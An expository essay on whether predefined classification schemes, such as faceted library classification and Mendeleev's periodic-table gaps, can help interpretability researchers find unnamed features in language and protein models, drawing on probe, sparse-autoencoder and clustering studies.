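# Using predefined classification schemes to find unnamed features in neural networks

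## What classification schemes and learned features are

During training, a neural network learns to represent properties of its inputs that no programmer specified. Researchers call these properties features. The field of interpretability studies them to understand what happens inside a trained network. Some features correspond to familiar concepts, such as a city or a grammatical tense, while others have no existing name. A classification scheme is a set of categories, and relations among them, that someone fixes before looking at the material to be classified. Library subject headings and the periodic table are examples.

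Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues features researchers have extracted from language models. People browsing its features for the language model GPT-2 found many with a coherent meaning for which they knew no exact word in any language they spoke. This is an anecdote, but anyone who searches a network with a predefined list of concepts faces the same problem, because the list contains only concepts its author could already name.

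*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to interpreting neural networks. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a set of concepts and look for the parts of the network that match them. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives the usual objection to starting with concepts, which is that a method relying on a fixed set can miss whatever is new in the network's own representations. Whether this limitation makes a predefined scheme the wrong tool for finding unnamed features depends on what features are and on the kind of scheme used.

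### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads a text x and, at each layer, computes a list of d numbers, called activations, which represent the text as a point f(x) in d-dimensional space. A typical value of d is 4,096. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to a text, which can indicate, for example, whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs. By this definition, a feature exists even if no network has learned it. Interpretability mostly needs a narrower definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that some network represents internally.

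The most common account of how networks do this is the linear representation hypothesis. It gives each feature a direction in activation space and treats the activations as a weighted sum of directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, or in short f(x) = Az(x).

Here zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the text, aᵢ is its direction, and the directions form the columns of the matrix A. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The model's activations for the headline would be the sum of a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for championship matches, one for events in England, one for decisive victories and a few more, with nearly all other features at zero. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have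 directions, from a strong version, that all concepts do. The weak version has had a good deal of practical success, though the strong version is false for some models.

M, the number of features, is probably far larger than d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks fit the extra features in by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a toy case in which two neurons represent five concepts. For example, neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", and A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple". If "dog" and "heart" are active together, they may be mistaken for "apple", so superposition works only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since any one text touches on a tiny share of what people can write about. Cammarata disputes this picture in *Neural Networks Are Already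 Clean*, arguing that most single neurons already have one main function.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from activations, for instance whether the text mentions a cat. A linear probe takes the inner product of the activations with a vector b. Under the linear hypothesis the result is

⟨b, f(x)⟩ = Σⱼ zⱼ(x)⟨b, aⱼ⟩,

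so a good cat probe needs an inner product of 1 with the cat direction and close to 0 with every other direction. The feature directions need not be perpendicular to one another, as Garg and colleagues show with a cat feature and a happy feature. To put invented numbers on it, let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap heavily, yet the probe (1, −0.75) returns exactly 1 for cat and 0 for happy.

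A feature can have a direction even if no linear probe can detect it. Suppose a layer has to store m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million concepts with a hundred active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is therefore large enough for nonlinear decoding but far too small for linear decoding. Both figures set the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so they are more reliable as a comparison than as thresholds. Even so, a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

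A probe also needs somebody to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, which it learns along the way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. In their design the first layer computes a strength for each dictionary entry,

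uᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · f + cᵢ),

where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer adds up the entries' directions wᵢ in those strengths and a constant vector, which gives the reconstruction f̂ = c₀ + Σᵢ uᵢwᵢ. Training minimises the average of

‖f − f̂‖² + λ Σᵢ uᵢ‖wᵢ‖.

The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One entry responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

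Templeton and colleagues call such entries features, while other researchers prefer to call them latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as a concept the model actually operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. This caution is justified because, in the dictionary of 34 million latents, roughly 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent can also split into narrower ones (feature splitting) or fail to activate on cases it should cover (feature absorption).

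SAEs do not supply names either. Templeton and colleagues labelled one latent "transit infrastructure" after reading the texts that activate it, which concern trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Its weak activations include assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The network's category may be closer to "passage" than to transport, or the weak activations may be noise, since very weak ones often mean little. Either way, the English label is a guess at what the category covers, and there is no good guess for the wordless entries in the GPT-2 catalogue.

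### Lists, hierarchies, grids and relations

The simplest scheme is a flat list, such as joy, anger, fear and disgust. It doesn't show how its members are related, so it gives no clue to what is missing. A hierarchy places each category inside a broader one. For example, Siamese cats are cats and cats are mammals, so whatever is true of all mammals must be true of Siamese cats.

A grid describes each item by its value on several attributes. Kwasnik (1999), in *The role of classification in knowledge representation*, calls a grid with two attributes a paradigm. In a small paradigm of English kinship terms, the rows are relationships and the columns are female, male and either. The first three rows are mother, father, parent; daughter, son, child; and sister, brother, sibling. The fourth row has aunt, uncle and an empty cell, because English has no everyday word for a parent's sibling of either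 sex. We can find this unnamed concept by looking for the empty cell, and the cell's row and column define it exactly.

Librarians call a scheme with several independent attributes a faceted classification. The best-known example is the Colon Classification of the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972). Earlier library schemes tried to list every subject in advance, whereas Ranganathan had the cataloguer analyse each subject into facets and build its class mark from them. He held that all facets fall under exactly five fundamental categories. *Shiyali Ramamrita Ranganathan*, a study of his work, lists these as personality, matter, energy, space and time. For a book on the treatment of the lungs in India in the 1950s, the lungs are personality, treatment is energy, India is space, the 1950s are time, and matter is left empty.

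According to Kwasnik, making a faceted scheme involves choosing the facets, developing the values of each, using them to analyse items, and settling the order in which to cite the facets. None of this requires complete knowledge of the material, which is a large advantage when studying a network whose contents are mostly unknown. Five facets with ten values each need only fifty terms but yield 100,000 combinations, most of which don't match a book in any library. By 1960 the British Classification Research Group had come to treat fundamental categories of this sort as a provisional guide, and warned against imposing them mechanically on a subject.

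A scheme may also consist of relations, such as "is the capital of" or "is the opposite of". Relations can pick out an item without mentioning any of its properties. For example, "the thing that is to Japan as Paris is to France" picks out Tokyo.

### What Mendeleev's gaps predicted

The periodic table is the classic example of a classification scheme that led people to things it did not yet contain. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by increasing atomic weight, with chemically similar elements in the same line. Ross's *Causal Explanation and the Periodic Table* describes one line made up of lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and caesium, which all have a large atomic volume and a combining power of 1. To keep similar elements together, Mendeleev had to leave some places empty. In his 1871 version, he provisionally named three of the missing elements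 eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon. Chemists later found all three, discovering gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Blinder's *Filling the Gaps in Mendeleev's Periodic Table* (2011) describes their properties as very close to Mendeleev's predictions.

The table of 1869 already has the entry "? = 68" in aluminium's row for the element later named gallium, whose measured atomic weight is 69.7. The same reasoning works for germanium, which falls between silicon and tin in its family. The midpoint of silicon's atomic weight (28.1) and tin's (118.7) is 73.4, and germanium's measured weight is 72.6.

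Philosophers of science disagree about whether the periodic table explains anything or only classifies. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri wrote in 1997 that it classifies facts without explaining them, much like the Dewey decimal system, which sorts library books by subject. Ross replies that the modern table does explain. She holds that a figure has causal structure if it shows a cause that can vary, an effect that can vary, and how changing the cause would change the effect. An element's position in the modern table gives its number of protons, and with it the arrangement of its electrons, and changing these changes the chemistry. Ernest Rutherford did this in 1919 when he turned nitrogen into oxygen by bombarding it with alpha particles. Changing a book's Dewey number has no comparable effect on the book. Critics object that nobody has derived the order in which electrons fill their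 shells from quantum mechanics. Ross answers that an explanation would never be finished if it also had to explain everything it rests on, which seems right.

Early periodic tables ordered the elements by atomic weight, which does not cause chemical behaviour. Adding neutrons to an atom changes its weight but leaves its chemistry much the same. Mendeleev said that he had a law without knowing its cause. He could still use his table to predict new elements because atomic weight correlates reliably with the number of protons. Where that correlation fails, ordering by weight misplaces elements. Tellurium is heavier than iodine but belongs before it, because tellurium has 52 protons and iodine has 53. Mendeleev put the two in the right order, but he thought tellurium's weight had been measured wrongly. Tellurium is in fact heavier because it has more neutrons.

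So a scheme can predict without explaining, but it can predict only if a thing's position in it constrains the thing's other properties. A librarian can infer from an unused Dewey number what a book with that number would be about, but nothing else about the book. Similarly, the empty cell beside "aunt" and "uncle" fixes what the missing word would mean, but gives no reason to think that any speaker or network has a use for the concept. An empty cell in a grid of attributes is evidence about a network only if the network's features already vary regularly along those attributes.

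### Combinations, gaps and outsiders

A feature is unnamed only relative to a particular scheme, meaning that it matches no single category in that scheme. A feature for cats, for example, would be unnamed if the scheme were a list of the chemical elements. The GPT-2 entries that no reader could find a word for were unnamed relative to a much larger scheme, the vocabulary of the languages those readers knew.

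Some unnamed features are combinations, which the scheme can express by joining its terms. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. No ordinary list has an entry for fingers around a fish, but "finger" and "fish" together describe it. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to mention a tree standing alone and has to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They use this example to argue that an efficient dictionary should keep the parts separate. The argument doesn't apply if the two things always occur together, because no data could then distinguish them.

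A gap is a feature that researchers predict from an empty place in the scheme, as Mendeleev predicted gallium from his periodic table. Every cell of a grid is a combination of attribute values, so gaps and combinations overlap in what they can express. Gaps are distinctive because researchers can predict a missing feature's properties from its neighbours before anyone has found it, and the prediction can be wrong.

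An outsider is a feature that no combination of the scheme's terms can express. Researchers who analysed a small network that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) found that it used a Fourier transform, which works with waves of different frequencies. A scheme based on how people add, with digits and carries, has no term for frequency and no way to build one, but the feature is easy to describe once terms for waves are added. Argon was an outsider in chemistry. When William Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh isolated it in 1894, it fitted none of the vacant places in Mendeleev's table, which eventually needed a new column.

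Forecasts from gaps also depend on the features being systematic with respect to the scheme, meaning that their behaviour on some of its categories predicts their behaviour on the others. In library science, the textbook chapter *Understanding Classification* uses "systematic" differently, for a classification whose categories and their relationships are governed by principles. A scheme can be systematic in that sense while a network's features are not. For example, if a latent has an average activation of 5 on red circles, 3 on blue circles and 4 on red squares, and colour and shape add independently to the activation, it should average 2 on blue squares. A measurement near 2 counts in favour of systematicity, and a measurement of 9 counts against it. Features could also be systematic under a different rule, as long as it carries over from the categories a researcher has tested to those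 still untested. The same latent may follow such a rule under one scheme and under no other.

Applying a classification scheme to a network therefore raises two questions. The first is whether searching with the scheme finds unnamed features faster or more reliably than reading through latents one at a time. The second is when the scheme fails to apply because features vary across categories in ways that the tested categories do not predict.

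## Setting aside the known concepts and examining what remains

The simplest way to search for unnamed features with a classification scheme is to mark everything in the network that the scheme covers and read what remains. If the scheme covers 600 of 1,000 groups of activations, a researcher has 400 left to read. The search is efficient only if those 400 contain a larger share of unnamed features than the original 1,000. The method also requires a rule for deciding when a category covers something, and the size and content of the remainder depend heavily on that rule.

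### Clusters that match no linguistic category

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran news sentences through it and kept its activations for about 210,000 word occurrences, which they grouped by hierarchical clustering. Each occurrence starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. For clusters A and B with means μ_A and μ_B, a merger adds

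(|A| · |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where |A| is the number of occurrences in A. They stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer, a number they picked by hand because two standard methods for choosing it gave unreliable results.

Next they tagged every occurrence with categories that linguists and psychologists had already drawn up. These included parts of speech, semantic tags, grammatical tags, the word groups of the lexical database WordNet, capitalisation, suffixes and position in the sentence. A cluster c matches a category z if

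(occurrences in c tagged z) / (all occurrences in c) ≥ 0.9.

In BERT's last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capitalisation. No other family of categories matched more than 96 clusters. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones raised the share of clusters that matched a part of speech from 30% to 50%. So about 200 clusters had failed to match only because the original tags were finer than the network's groupings.

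Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, ran the same procedure on seven models and averaged the results over layers. The share of clusters that matched no category was 27.6% in XLM-R and 34.0% in multilingual BERT, both trained on many languages. In the other five models it was between 48.4% and 56.4%, with XLNet the highest. It would be a mistake to conclude that linguists' categories describe the multilingual models best. Those models split words into many short fragments, and a large share of their clusters matched only because the words in them had a string of letters in common. (Sajjad and colleagues print the matching rule with the size of the category in the denominator instead of the size of the cluster. Taken literally, a cluster could then match "noun" only by containing 90% of all nouns, so this is probably a slip.)

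Many of the unmatched clusters were mixtures of known categories. One contained the names of countries and the adjectives that go with them. Another contained verbs about thinking in several forms, so no single verb form covered 90% of it. Combinations of three of the scheme's categories accounted for a majority of the unmatched clusters. Describing the verb cluster this way still leaves out the meaning its verbs share, because the scheme had no suitable category for it. Sajjad and colleagues call these leftover meanings novel concepts, and they think that describing them will take richer annotations or human readers.

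Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators read 279 clusters chosen at random from BERT's last layer, whether or not they had matched a category. The annotators found 243 of them meaningful and needed 174 different labels to describe them. Some clusters separated land, sea and air animals, and others separated baseball players from soccer players. Another grouped mothers, aunts and grannies with maids, nannies and housekeepers, even where the sentence didn't indicate the housekeeper's sex. The standard tagsets lack these categories, but all of them are easy to describe in English. If BERT has features for which people have no concept, they are more likely to be among the 36 clusters that the annotators didn't find meaningful. Those clusters may equally be accidents of the clustering, and reading them isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

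Two of the most interesting clusters consist of decimal numbers, one of percentages and the other of sums of money. Both match the part-of-speech tag for cardinal numbers, so a researcher who set aside every matched cluster would miss the distinction between them. The 90% rule checks only whether a cluster lies inside a category, not how much of the category it fills. The remainder therefore includes features that cut across the scheme's categories but omits those that subdivide them, even though either kind could be unnamed.

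Clustering also puts each word occurrence in exactly one cluster. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of many features, so a cluster can reflect only the few that contribute most to the distances between activations. A weak feature might not produce its own cluster at any setting, even if it is present in thousands of sentences.

### Subcategories that a probe invents

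In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) devised latent subclass learning, a method that looks for subdivisions directly. They point out that clustering tends to follow whatever varies most in the activations, such as word sense, while an ordinary probe can find only the categories in its labels. Their probe learns one coarse distinction from labels, such as whether a phrase refers to a named entity (a person, place, date and so on). It must then divide the positive cases into classes of its own.

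An ordinary probe with a yes-or-no answer computes

P(yes) = σ(w · f), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where f stands for the activations and w for the weights it learns. Michael and colleagues replace the single w with N weight vectors, 32 in their experiments, and compute

S = e^(w₁·f) + e^(w₂·f) + … + e^(w_N·f), P(yes) = σ(log S) = S/(1 + S).

The answer is yes if any of the N scores is high enough, and the probe assigns the phrase to the class with the highest score. Suppose there are three classes and a phrase scores 2, −1 and −1. Then S is about 8.1, the probability of yes is 0.89, and the phrase goes into class 1. The training labels only record whether the phrase is an entity, so they don't define what class 1 means.

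These labels give the probe no reason to use more than a few classes. Michael and colleagues therefore add two terms to what training minimises. Let C be the probe's probability distribution over classes for one phrase, C̄ the average of these distributions over a batch of phrases, and H the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log N when all classes have equal shares. The full objective is

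(yes-or-no error) + α(log N − H(C̄)) + β · (average of H(C)).

The α term rewards using many classes overall, and the β term rewards choosing a class confidently for each phrase. When α equals β, as in the main experiments, the two together maximise the mutual information between phrases and classes. On named entities in a large version of BERT, the terms raised the effective number of classes from 2.85 to 7.00, compared with 9.71 in the human annotation. The probe's accuracy on the original yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%.

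Some of the invented classes match annotators' categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the older model ELMo scored 0.81 for persons and BERT scored 0.70 for dates. Both scored 0.03 or less for events, laws and languages, which probably require more world knowledge to recognise.

Other classes were new. The annotators had divided numbers into cardinals ("three") and ordinals ("third"). In both models, the probe grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals separate. It also differed from the annotators on semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. The annotation scheme PropBank numbers the main participants in a verb's action, with ARG0 usually the doer and ARG1 usually the thing acted on. In BERT, the probe used the equivalent of 18.7 classes for roles where the annotators used 8.7. The classes containing doers were fairly pure (a precision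 of 0.52), but each held only a small part of all doers (a recall of 0.17), so the probe had split ARG0 into several narrower roles. This is plausible because PropBank's numbered roles mean somewhat different things for different verbs, but the scores don't show what each narrower role means.

Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power. If the probe finds a recognisable category without labels for it, the category is probably prominent in the activations, but failure to find one is weak evidence that it is absent. The test works well for persons and dates, because agreement with annotators is unlikely to be a coincidence. It works less well for the new categories, which have no existing annotations to compare against. The α term also pushes the probe to divide the positive cases even if they have no natural division, which is a reason to run control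 experiments that test for imposed structure. The division of numbers, for example, could merely reflect English writers' tendency to spell out small numbers and use digits for large ones.

Even so, the method addresses the weakness of the clustering studies. Its scheme has only one category, "entity" or "semantic role", which directs the search to a region where finer distinctions are likely. The method could recover distinctions such as percentages and sums of money, which the 90% rule would have set aside as plain numbers.

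### Reserving part of an autoencoder for the scheme

A researcher can also separate the known from the unknown while training an SAE, by reserving some latents for the scheme's categories and leaving the others free. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 in *AlignSAE*. They first fine-tuned the model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, and these six relations made up the scheme. The SAE had one reserved latent, or slot, for each relation and 10,000 free latents. Its input was GPT-2's activations at the end of a question such as "Where did Jesse Kian Tate go to college?"

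They trained the SAE for 100 rounds on reconstruction alone and then for 500 rounds on the full objective,

L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_bind + 0.01 L_dec + 0.5 L_val.

L_rec is an SAE's usual penalty for inaccurate reconstruction. L_sparse is the usual penalty for heavy use of the dictionary, but here it applies only to the free latents. The other three terms tie the slots to the scheme.

The binding loss makes the correct slot the most active one. If s_q is the activation of the slot for relation q, and the question is about relation r, then

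L_bind = −log( e^(s_r) / Σ_q e^(s_q) ).

This equals log 6, or about 1.79, when all six slots are equally active, and it approaches zero as the correct slot becomes more active relative to the others.

The decorrelation loss discourages the free latents from carrying the same information as the slots. It adds up the squared covariance of every slot with every free latent:

L_dec = Σ_r Σ_j cov(s_r, u_j)²,

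where u_j is the activation of free latent j. Without such a term, the SAE could satisfy the binding loss and still spread "university" over dozens of free latents.

The value loss trains the correct slot to carry information about the answer as well as the type of question. A small auxiliary network predicts the first token of the answer from the slot's activation, which is a single number. L_val is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right token. It ended at about 3.4, which corresponds to a choice among about 30 equally likely tokens, so the slot carries some information about the answer but is far from determining it.

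At layer 6, the middle of the network, the correct slot was the most active one for every test question in familiar wording and for 91% of questions in new wording. Yang and colleagues then tested whether the slots affect GPT-2's answers. They took a question about one relation, added the direction of another relation's slot to the activations, and counted a success if GPT-2 gave the same person's answer for the second relation. For example, GPT-2 correctly answered a question about a birth date with 24 March 1964, but answered "Wesleyan University" when the university direction was added. Since the added direction was the same for every person, the slot seems to select which attribute GPT-2 looks up, while the rest of the activations identify the person.

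The abstract gives the success rate of these swaps as 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7% at the best layer and strength. The lower figure is safer to use because the measurements behind it are reported in full. In about three quarters of the failures, the answer was wrong but of the right type, such as the wrong field of study for a question switched to field of study. At five times the best strength, the success rate fell to 23%.

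Yang and colleagues also removed the special terms one at a time. Without the binding loss, the correct slot was the most active no more often than chance, and swaps succeeded 5% of the time. Without decorrelation, binding was still moderately accurate, at 69% on new wordings, but swaps again succeeded only 5% of the time, presumably because the free latents still carried the relations. Without the value loss, binding fell to chance even though the binding loss was still in place, yet 72% of swaps succeeded at a very high strength.

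The swaps worked much less well on questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" With 20 relations, the correct slot was the most active at both steps in every case, but at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, less than 3% succeeded. A slot can therefore indicate a relation perfectly but have little effect on the answer. In a larger trial with 91 relations from a public database of facts, the correct slot was the most active for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wordings or people.

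Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one mapping is "a product of the supervised training objective" and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. Their results show that a linear encoder can extract the six relations from the activations, and that the resulting directions influence the output. But they would probably have obtained a separate slot for each relation even if GPT-2 spread each one over many directions. The same caution applies to G-SAE, which Härle and colleagues developed independently in 2025 and which also ties chosen latents to labelled concepts.

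In principle, the 10,000 free latents are the remainder to search for unnamed features, since training has pushed the known relations out of them. Yang and colleagues used them only to keep the reconstruction accurate and did not search them for new concepts. However, the decorrelation loss can distort what it leaves behind. Suppose GPT-2 had an unnamed feature that is active mostly on questions about employers. A free latent that captured it faithfully would covary with the employer slot, and training would penalise that covariance. Training might therefore lose unnamed features related to the scheme, which are the ones the scheme is most likely to lead to, though unrelated features would survive.

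Van Eck, Gogishvili and colleagues (2025), in *PLM-eXplain*, made a similar split in the activations of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) much as other language models learn from text. They used an encoder to turn the activations into 34 numbers that stand for known biochemical properties, such as how strongly a region repels water, and a remainder of several hundred numbers. To remove the known properties from the remainder, they trained a second network to predict them from it and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail, though some traces of the properties were left.

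In one task, adding the remainder to the 34 properties improved predictions of which proteins travel in the small vesicles that cells release. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one type of classifier improved from 0.74 to 0.77 and another from 0.73 to 0.78. This doesn't show that the remainder contains anything new to biology. Van Eck and colleagues point out that their 34 properties leave out certain chemical modifications of proteins already known to matter for this task, so the remainder probably contains those. They call the remainder opaque and suggest that an SAE could help decode it. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues identified a new concept in what remained, so the value of these methods for discovery is still untested.

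### Are sparse autoencoders better at unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that researchers have mostly judged SAEs on the wrong task. They think SAEs work poorly for acting on concepts chosen in advance but well for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. If they are right, that is a reason to use probes for the known concepts and SAEs for the rest.

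Peng and colleagues take their evidence about known concepts from two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising because an SAE computes its latents from the activations and reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so the latents hold less information.

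For unknown concepts they rely mainly on two studies. In the first, a study of hypothesis generation led by Movva, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The second study, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how a language model completes a rhyming couplet. The model wrote "rabbit" at the end of the second line, but a latent for the word became active at the end of the first, where few people would have thought to train a probe for it.

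Peng and colleagues also explain why a latent's unreliability matters less in discovery. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only half of the headlines about protests. It detects protests poorly, but a researcher can still use it to form the hypothesis that protests attract readers. The researcher can then test the hypothesis without the latent, by labelling all the headlines directly.

They consider two replies. The first is that the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve known concepts, so success elsewhere is no reason to invest more in SAEs. They respond by listing open questions in auditing, medicine and the social sciences for which nobody can specify the relevant concepts beforehand. The second is that their distinction is too sharp, because SAEs may yet become competitive on known concepts. They largely accept this and cite recent work in which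 careful selection of latents made steering more effective.

The argument about unreliable latents seems logically sound to me, but the evidence for the position as a whole is weaker than it looks.

The rhyming study had no competing method for comparison, and the headline study comes from some of the same researchers. "Unknown" is also a weaker term here than "unnamed". Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer the question, and they give "surprise" as an example of a familiar concept that would qualify. The last step of their method is to describe each latent in ordinary language, so it fails for any latent that can't be described that way. The position paper therefore supports using SAEs to find overlooked concepts, but has little bearing on concepts for which there are no words.

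### Protein latents without a database label

Proteins allow a stricter test, because biologists have spent decades labelling them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the six layers of a small protein language model called ESM-2, turning 320 numbers per amino acid into 10,240 latents. For their classification scheme, they used 433 categories from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators mark features such as binding sites and domains (functional regions) on each protein.

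They scored each latent against each category with an adapted F1 score:

precision = (labelled amino acids on which the latent is active) / (all amino acids on which it is active),

recall = (labelled domains in which it is active at least once) / (all labelled domains),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Counting recall by domain keeps latents from scoring low just because they are narrower than the category. One latent is active on just two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set, and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its ordinary recall is 0.011, while its recall by domain is 1. A latent counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

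In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched, covering up to 143 categories. At most 46 of the model's own neurons in any layer matched, covering 15 categories. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no latent matched a biological category, though hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. The biological matches therefore depended on what the model had learned.

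Across all layers, fewer than a fifth of the latents received a Swiss-Prot label. That leaves more than 8,000 unlabelled latents in a typical layer, so setting aside the known ones hardly reduces the number to examine. The remainder does contain real structure. For example, one unlabelled latent picks out the hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral-shaped motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with many different functions. What remains also depends on the network. According to the revised abstract of *InterPLM*, a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters captures substantially more interpretable concepts than the version with 8 million.

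The most convincing discoveries in the study came from latents that did match a category. One of these is active on a single amino acid within the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif recorded for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro, so Swiss-Prot was missing the label. A latent for the peptidase S1 domain revealed missing labels in the same way. They examined what remained within a matched latent, the cases where it was active but the label was absent. An ordinary evaluation would have counted these as errors of the latent.

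A third case did begin with latents that Swiss-Prot did not label. One cluster of them responds to bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one such protein, curators had marked the binding sites for magnesium and for the molecule that carries the sugar, and these sites lie next to the positions where a latent from this cluster is active. Simon and Zou suggest that the corresponding positions in other proteins are also binding sites, but say this needs further validation.

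Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search for missing labels. They identified at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a hierarchy of protein shapes. They also found that 615 of 10,240 latents pick out consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples. They used these latents to match at least 8,077 of the unannotated proteins to better-known ones.

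These results are useful to biologists, but most of them fill in missing examples of categories that already had names, such as the Nudix box. Better candidates for unnamed features come from studies that select latents by what they predict. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive latents with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports latents associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some respond to features already known to stabilise nanobodies, such as disulfide bonds, and others to amino acids that nobody had previously characterised as stabilising. Laboratory experiments can test whether changing those amino acids alters the melting temperature.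 Selecting latents by what they predict leaves far fewer to examine than removing the known concepts does, because it keeps only those relevant to a specific question.

### Giving names to the remainder

After finding a promising latent in the remainder, researchers have to work out what it represents. Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do this. For each of 1,200 latents, the model received about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, along with their database entries, and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was barely correlated (0.11) with how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot category. This suggests that biologists' existing vocabulary can describe many latents that fall outside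 the scheme.

Discover-then-name models, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues introduced in 2024, automate naming for images. They use CLIP, a network that places images and texts in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". An SAE trained on CLIP's image activations gives each latent i a direction wᵢ. If t_v is the position of word v, the name of the latent is the word whose direction is closest:

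name(i) = the v that maximises (wᵢ · t_v) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖t_v‖).

A simple classifier then uses the named latents to recognise objects or scenes, so that people can read the reasons for its decisions. The scheme, here a long list of words, is applied only after the SAE has learned its latents, so it restricts their names but not which latents are learned. Each latent is given the closest word, even if no word fits. A latent for trees beside sidewalks would be named "tree" or "sidewalk", and a latent for something unlike any word on the list would get a wrong name. A low similarity to every word suggests a poor match, so sorting the latents by their similarity to the closest word would be one way to list candidates for unnamed features.

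Neologism learning avoids the fixed vocabulary by adding a word to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed this in 2025, on the grounds that people and machines divide the world into different concepts and need new words to discuss them. Researchers add one new word to a language model's vocabulary and collect texts that exhibit the concept. They then train only the vector e that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model as it was, to minimise

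−Σ log P(text | prompt containing the new word; e).

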